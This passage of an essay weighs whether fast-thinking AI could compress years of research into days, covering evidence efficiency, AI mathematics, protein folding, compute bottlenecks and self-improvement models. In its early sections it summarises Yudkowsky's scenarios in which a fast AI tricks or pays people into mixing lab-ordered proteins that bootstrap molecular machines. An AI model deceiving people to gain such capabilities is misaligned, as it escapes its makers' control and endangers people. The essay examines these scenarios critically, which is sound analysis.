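Epoch AI finds that most robot parts are not in short supply. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate movement. Current suppliers could make enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly thirty times the 2025 output of humanoids. If output doubled every six months, manufacturers would reach that ceiling in two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it as demand grows. Researchers who think faster could help by finding a gearbox that is easier to make, or a robot design that needs fewer of them. Suppliers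 would then have to test the new part for wear and equip a plant to produce it.

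## How far thought can go without new data

A fast mind would lose less time to slow experiments if it could learn more from the results people already have. When Kelly objects that nobody has the data to explain ageing, he assumes that analysing the existing data more cleverly would not reveal much more. Yudkowsky argued the opposite in the same year, 2008. He thinks people waste nearly all the evidence they collect, so a good enough thinker would need far fewer observations than human scientists do.

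### Yudkowsky's story

He made the case in a short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average person would have an IQ of 140 on our scale and one in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One day the stars start to brighten or dim, one star a second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes add up to about 4.2 million bits, roughly half a megabyte, over a month and a half, and then stop for ten years.

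Scientists notice that the bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. By the time a second grid arrives, a leading theory is that the first is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second grid fits that theory if the objects have moved slightly. The third shows how their motion is changing, and the theory needs a major revision, but the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

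The grids turn out to be frames of a video from slow and rather stupid aliens, who are probably running the human world as a simulation. People work out the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access, read a few of their physics papers and solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding. They then trick an alien into mixing some vials, which produce self-assembling machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

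The people in the story represent a fast AI, and the aliens represent its makers. The people think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, which is about 20,000 times the limit that the speed of light would set for a brain-sized machine in our universe. They are also brilliant, and there is a whole civilisation of them. The story therefore gives little idea of what one ordinary mind would do at ten thousand times human speed, but its point about evidence doesn't depend on the speed.

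Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that watches the world through a webcam and adjusts the probability of every hypothesis as evidence comes in. He writes that it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from the first frame, he adds, if it saw how a blade of grass bends. The third frame matters because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed is changing.

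The claim rests on the principle that one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. If a theory of physics fits into a one-kilobyte computer program, there are at most 2<sup>8000</sup> programs of that size, and 8,000 perfectly informative bits could single out the right one. Each grid in the story contains more than 500 times that many bits. Yudkowsky compares human scientists with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that tries every hypothesis a computer could run and favours the simpler ones. He concludes that, by that standard, even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently.

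Real bits are rarely that informative. Yudkowsky notes that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit unrelated to a question doesn't help answer it. The ideal method also needs far more computation than any physical computer could do. A machine that runs a million times faster can try a million times as many programs, but this covers only about 20 more bits of program length out of 8,000. People may well use their data much worse than the ideal method would, but speed alone would close hardly any of that gap.

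### What a falling apple leaves out

In the reply *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist writing as titotal accepts that a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from a few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch would shift more than its edges, and some markings would vanish on one side as new ones appeared on the other. That would be enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A few more frames would suggest constant acceleration. After that, extra frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

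Many theories predict the same frames of a falling apple. The apple might be falling because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, because of some hidden property like electric charge, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a huge mass out of sight, about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than anything in the picture, so a mind that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to favour it.

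Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for anyone to see them move together, so watching them would seem to count against Newton's theory. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the gravitational force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds each would move little more than a nanometre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more, so a webcam video would not reveal the attraction by accident. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

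Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The classic evidence is that Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and that the sun bends passing starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree. A video of an apple shows neither effect. titotal reveals at the end of the post that both of its pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics, so a mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

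Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. The spaceship example also supports Yudkowsky more than titotal. Einstein began working toward general relativity from the thought that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a mind that took the spaceship seriously would have made a good start. But it could not tell from the video whether the theory was true, and a researcher who wants to build something needs to know that.

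titotal admits that real AIs would have far more than three frames to work with, and expects that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws of physics much faster than they did. For research, the disagreement that matters is over how often existing results already contain the answer.

### Missing data, missing ideas and too much calculation

A question can stay open for three reasons. The data may be missing, so that the remaining theories all fit everything observed so far. The calculation may be intractable, so that known facts and laws determine the answer but working it out takes too many steps. Or nobody may have thought of the explanation or method that would answer the question with the facts and computers available.

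Both missing ideas and missing data delayed general relativity. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described the kind of geometry that Einstein would need, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. A fast thinker might have removed a good part of those 56 years, although Einstein also built on later work on light and electromagnetism. In 1915 Einstein also predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, but astronomers could not confirm this until the eclipse of May 1919, three and a half years later.

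Extra thinking time can produce missing ideas if the mind is good enough to have them. It can't supply missing data, though it can help a researcher choose which data to collect. It helps with intractable calculations only when a shortcut exists, because a faster mind has more time to look for a better method but doesn't automatically get a faster computer for its simulations.

Sometimes a problem that seems to need too much calculation only needs a new idea. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026 and released it for experts to study. Even if the disproof is right, a method that beats the old limit could still be too slow to use in practice.

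It is often hard to know in advance what is holding up a field. Kelly may be right that thought alone won't explain ageing, but before 1915 an astronomer could have said the same about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein then explained with general relativity, using existing observations.

### Mathematics, a field without experiments

A proof requires no observations, so mathematics is the best place to see what thought can achieve on its own. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and claimed progress on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed progress covers about 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

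OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person who thinks at ten tokens a second would need between three and a half working days and fourteen working weeks to think that much. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, including the failures.

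Those are small amounts of thought for problems that people had failed to solve for years. One of the claimed results concerns a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On a typical problem, then, the model succeeded without centuries of subjective time, probably because it used better ideas or drew on useful results from other fields. A few of the best-known results may have taken much more work, because OpenAI used a different procedure for them.

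It is less clear how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Still, the withdrawals illustrate the risk that a mind working much faster than anyone can check it could build years of further work on a sign error.

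A computer can do some of the checking if somebody translates the proof into a language such as Lean, where a program can verify every step. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had done this for the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results had formal proofs. Lean can't check whether the translated statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched for OpenAI's results.

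Lean code can fail to match the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge examined it and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result, according to Hindustan Times.

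By the end of November, independent reviewers had not settled whether the October manuscripts were correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of them to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the manuscripts that had not been formally checked, which were the majority. One manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found the result useful for his own work but did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

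Checking can be much quicker when the whole proof is already written in Lean. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Translation into Lean has also sped up. Quanta Magazine notes that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that the company said in November it could do the same in 30 hours.

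Human understanding takes longer than either step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying the Riemann proof for insights. A fast mind could use a computer-verified result without waiting for them. Pure mathematics therefore comes close to meeting the serial-speedup argument's requirements, because it needs no outside data and machines can reliably check most of their own work. The same article raises the possibility that this kind of ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

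### Protein folding and the week-long scenario

Proteins are a better test for the physical sciences. A protein is a chain of molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky imagined that a fast AI would solve this problem well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It would email the designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, then pay somebody to mix the vials, or trick them into it. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine that could follow instructions, perhaps sent as sound through the beaker, and build better machines. He guessed that this would take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding.

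In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, in a contest whose organisers kept the measured structures secret. Six years later, nobody has built molecular machines of the kind Yudkowsky described.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 measured structures, rather than working the shapes out from the laws of physics. Scientists had collected those structures over several decades, often by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays from it, which could take months or years for a single protein. AlphaFold also compared the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so the sequences contain clues about which parts lie close together.

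Both sides can find support in AlphaFold. Biologists had collected many of its protein sequences for other reasons, and the sequences were in databases for years before anyone could make full use of the clues in them. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data. People had been getting far less out of their evidence than it contained. But AlphaFold's success gives no reason to think that a program could have made these predictions without the measurements, however long it ran.

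Accurate predictions have not removed the laboratory work either. Biologists often start from a predicted structure and then measure the real one when details matter, such as exactly how a drug attaches. A single predicted shape also leaves out much of how a protein moves and what it does among thousands of other molecules. Yudkowsky's AI would also have to solve the reverse problem of finding a sequence for a protein that performs a chosen task. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins, but they commonly make a batch of candidates and test which ones work.

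The history since 2020 is good evidence that predicting structures was not the only major obstacle to molecular machines. It is much weaker evidence against the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that can't plan a project, and the people who use it think at human speed. An AI thinking ten thousand times faster than a human would have about 190 subjective years for design work during Yudkowsky's week. But it would have few chances to learn from mistakes, because the fastest laboratories he mentions took 72 hours to deliver, which leaves time for two rounds. Nearly everything would have to work the first or second time, so the AI would have to predict very accurately how machines that nobody had built would behave.

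### The cost of simulating chemistry

Quantum mechanics describes how the atoms and electrons in those machines behave, so in principle a computer could calculate what any molecule will do. In a later post, titotal argued that the computation needed to do this accurately severely limits how far even a superintelligence could get without a laboratory.

An exact calculation becomes many times larger with each particle. In the simplest case, where each particle has two possible states, every extra particle doubles the work. Chemists therefore use approximations. The work for one of the most accurate standard methods grows with the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. A cheaper and less reliable method grows roughly with the cube. These rules determine how much a more powerful computer helps:

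| How the work grows | With 10,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of the size | 22 times larger | 100 times larger |
| Seventh power of the size | 3.7 times larger | 7.2 times larger |
| Doubles with each particle | 13 more particles | 20 more particles |

With a million times more computing, the accurate method could therefore handle a molecule of about 140 atoms instead of 20, but even a small protein has more than a thousand.

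Some readers replied that a designer only needs an answer good enough to choose between designs. People had also doubted that computers could solve protein folding, because simplified versions of it belong to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins without solving the general problem. Similarly, chemists can run demanding quantum calculations on many small groups of atoms and train a neural network on the results, which then estimates the forces in larger molecules with a tiny fraction of the computation. These training examples come from a computer, so a fast mind could produce more of them without waiting for a laboratory.

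This is a strong reply to the claim that accurate simulation always takes too much computation. But the networks are most reliable for arrangements of atoms that resemble their training examples, and a new kind of molecular machine would contain some that don't. Natural proteins are also a favourable case, since evolution has mostly kept the ones that fold reliably. A small error in the forces might not matter for a rough comparison of two designs, but it could easily matter for a machine with thousands of parts that all have to fit.

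Real molecules follow the exact laws of physics without any computation, so even an AI with good simulations would sometimes get an answer faster by having a molecule made and measured.

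## AI research, where the experiments are computations

To find out whether a new way of training models works, AI researchers write a program, train a model with it and test the result. They don't have to wait for someone to make a molecule, for cells to divide or for a factory to ship parts, so AI research seems to satisfy the inputs premise better than any laboratory science. It is also the field that matters most to the serial-speedup argument, because its product is better AI. If fast minds could do years of AI research in days, the improved minds could then work on other fields.

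But the experiments take computing power and calendar time. Training a leading model keeps a huge number of chips busy for weeks or months, however fast its designers think. Each training step slightly adjusts the weights produced by the previous step, so the steps have to run in order. To researchers thinking at 365 times human speed, a three-week run would seem to last 21 years. Extra chips can shorten the run only up to a point, because they have to combine their results after every step.

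AI research uses most of its computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. Without more chips, researchers would have to delay testing extra ideas or test them in smaller experiments.

### A model with two inputs

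How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for such questions. Let *L* be the amount of thought that goes into research, *K* the computing power available for experiments, and *Y* the pace of progress:

*Y* = (*aK*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments, and *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more computing per researcher when computing gets 1% cheaper relative to salaries. At an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only about half a percent more, because extra computing is of little use without extra people.

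Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *r* is −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5, and both inputs start at 1. The formula simplifies to 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*), so progress also starts at 1. Even unlimited thought can only double it, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for a project that spends half its time on experiments.

Whenever the elasticity is below 1, progress has a ceiling of *a*<sup>1/*r*</sup> times *K*. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. The table shows the pace of progress with *a* at 0.5 and computing held at 1:

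| Elasticity | *r* | 10 times the thought | 365 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 12 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 19 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 101 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

For the claim that years would shrink to days, the middle columns matter more than whether a ceiling exists, though people who argue about this model mostly argue about the ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling, yet 365 times as much thought speeds up progress only 19-fold. Doing a year of AI research in a day would take about 133,000 times as much thought at that elasticity, and about 1,400 times as much at an elasticity of 2.

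AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so computing used for one is unavailable for the other. If a laboratory moved a fifth of its experimental computing to running AI researchers, the ceiling in the worked case would fall from 2 to 1.6.

Another weakness of the formula here is that it measures thought as a single quantity, so a thousand researchers at human speed count the same as one researcher who is a thousand times faster. Economists usually correct for this with an exponent below 1 on research effort, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this exponent the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. A single fast mind would presumably duplicate less work, which favors speed over numbers, but it would need experimental results just as much.

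### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They used figures on staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to labor. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thought could replace computing quite easily and that progress would have no ceiling.

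They then changed one assumption, replacing raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model. Leading models grew enormously over the decade, and an experiment that was useful for understanding the leading model of 2016 might be of very little use for understanding that of 2024. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra thought without extra experiments achieves nothing.

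Both results come from the shrinking share of the companies' spending that went to wages. Computing got much cheaper, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as people do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the models kept growing. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it.

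The data are too limited to show which description is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which said that OpenAI's research in 2024 used a third as much computing as its training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the error wouldn't matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could ruin the second estimate. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu effectively assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant for ten years, as they acknowledge.

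The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated another way. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would cap progress at about 325 times the starting pace. That cap is so high that it would hardly matter for years, so whether the estimate is just above or just below 1 makes little difference.

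The dividing line does matter for an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu define as explosive growth in the quality of AI algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *F* is the research effort given by the two-input formula, then

rate of improvement in *A* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*F*<sup>*λ*</sup>

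Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* is the discount for working in parallel, and *φ* describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs *φ* + *λ* to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible on existing evidence. If it is below 1, limited computing puts a ceiling on *F* however much thought is added, so *φ* alone has to exceed 1. A fixed number of human researchers could then already set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

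### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited computing power probably would not hold back such an explosion until its late stages. He was responding partly to Epoch AI, which had cited American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Davidson calculates that this elasticity would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

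Davidson doubts that such figures carry over to AI. Economists typically measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. Their data also cover companies that hired more workers, not companies whose workers became smarter or started to think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. He suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, where people would take years.

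His best argument is that *K* should measure experiments rather than computing, since researchers need computing only to run experiments. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. *K* then rises along with *L*, so the argument for a ceiling can no longer assume that *K* is fixed.

The obvious answer is Whitfill and Wu's second assumption, that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that if progress had depended on these experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it did. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the decade than at the start. This is a good reply to the extreme version, in which extra thought is worthless without extra experiments.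 It works less well against a moderate version, because the companies also hired many researchers over those years, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Davidson also questions whether the ceiling could be low by asking how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of perfectly superintelligent researchers joined today's laboratories. They could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every piece of software involved. After talking to AI researchers, he thinks a limit below ten times the present pace is implausible and one below thirty times is doubtful. This is an informed guess about a situation nobody has observed, and Forethought labels the whole piece a rough research note.

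He concludes that *r* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which with equal weights means a ceiling of at least 32. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year from better software alone. A later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. People who take the possibility very seriously are therefore mostly discussing speedups of three to ten times over a whole year.

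### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the question without estimating an elasticity at all. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
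| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less, even though it has the same amount of computing, because its staff would barely have time to plan an experiment, let alone learn from it and plan the next. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output within a tenth of its year.

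AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think fast enough to do fifty years of work in one. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so anyone who thinks NormalCorp progresses ten times faster than SlowCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to progress about ten times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is a factor of 20, which would fit a year of progress in algorithms into about 18 days.

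Greenblatt and Lifland expect additional colleagues to get in each other's way, and count a fiftyfold increase in staff as only about three times as much work. They don't discount the fiftyfold increase in time, so most of the difference between the two companies comes from speed. AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years and NormalCorp has 4,000, so AutomatedCorp makes 20 times the progress with 2,500 times as much thought. In the two-input formula with equal weights, that corresponds to an *r* of about −0.12, which is inside the range that Davidson prefers.

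The assumed fiftyfold speed is modest by the standards of the classic argument. A factor of three comes from working around the clock and some more from better coordination, so the AIs would think at most about 17 times as fast as people. If people think at ten tokens a second, the AIs would need at most about 170, which several services of 2026 exceed. The post leaves out the extra cost of running a model fast, and assumes that ten H100s can run an AI equal to a top researcher at the full fiftyfold speed.

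The table also gives AutomatedCorp fifty years on 200,000 chips, whereas a real AutomatedCorp would have one calendar year on 10 million. A training run that could take five years on the table's schedule would have to finish in about five weeks, spread over 2.5 million chips, and many training runs would not divide so well. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this problem. That is reasonable if the question is how much computing limits research in total, but it leaves out the time each run takes, which faster thinking cannot shorten.

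They discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water will hardly increase the harvest. If AI companies already have about the right balance of people and chips, taking researchers away would similarly hurt more than adding them would help. Greenblatt doubts that the present balance is special, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either researchers or chips useless. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and wonder what would happen if they sped up to human pace. Some of them would wrongly say that computing was the real bottleneck.

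The alien example shows that a researcher's intuition about being near the limit is poor evidence, but not that the limit is far away. A one-week deadline is also unusually hard on people, because they take days to get started on a project and today's methods suit companies that have a year. Some of SlowCorp's troubles would come from this mismatch, and AutomatedCorp would gain nothing from not having them.

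In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader argued that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. He asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or step-by-step reasoning by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Such models are too weak to learn these skills, so every experiment would have given a negative result. A commenter replied that a laboratory could aim for a final training run about a thousand times smaller than it could afford, and run a great many experiments near that size. The commenter roughly estimated that this would sacrifice the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a tenfold speedup would recover in about five months. This approach would fail if the abilities the laboratory wanted appeared only in larger models.

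### What AI has done for programmers so far

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough programming and research for people to measure some of the effect. The largest numbers come from the AI companies. Anthropic reports that, in its test of how much a model can speed up some training code, its models managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. Yet Anthropic's own system card of September 2026, the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI.

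They are compatible if the test covers only a small part of what limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI can produce a "growth spurt" by improving one part of a system while another stays the same. Suppose training consists of two steps that take equal time, and AI makes one of them 52 times faster. The total time falls by slightly less than half. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Training code is a particularly easy target because timing it immediately shows whether a change has worked.

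Other figures from inside the companies support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. Anthropic says its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code to its products each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got estimates between 1.4 and 2 times.

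Researchers outside the AI companies find smaller effects, which shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (batches of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check). Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement.

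That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compare developers with coworkers in the same month to reach a more cautious main estimate of 1.46. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

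The code still needed review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same. That is reassuring, though this measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. They matched each developer who started using AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool up to autonomous agents, output rose by these factors:

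| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code therefore releases only 30% more software. More new apps appeared across four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data do not show which.

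Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of two-input formulas, one for each stage, in which people must add their own effort to what the AI produces. The best-fitting elasticity is 0.25, which makes *r* equal to −3. If the two inputs have equal weights, unlimited AI output would raise the output of a single stage by only 26%.

### The strength of the feedback loop

AI can make its developers more productive without setting off an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

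- Return to research: how much faster algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort.
- Response of research to AI: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- Response of AI to algorithms: how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the response of AI to algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The response of research to AI would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

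To see how close the industry is, they take Anthropic's survey at face value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. If the true gain was only twofold, it is a little over 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the researchers more than nine times as productive.

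So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but that conclusion is less secure than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the optimistic 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research has also been responding more strongly to AI, since the first language models did nothing for researchers and recent ones help a good deal.

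The calculation may also overstate the strength of the loop because it assumes that better algorithms are as good as more computing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large models. In their extreme example, an AI's capability equals its training computing multiplied by either that computing or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. Once the quality of the algorithms exceeds the computing, improving them further doesn't raise capability until somebody buys more chips. Better AI does bring in money for chips, but delays at chip factories slow that loop.

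In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. But in the same month, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". They may partly be describing different things. AI can do a growing share of the work of improving AI, as Amodei sees inside Anthropic, without the pace of improvement changing much, if something else limits that pace or the early gains are small.

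### Bottlenecks or early tools

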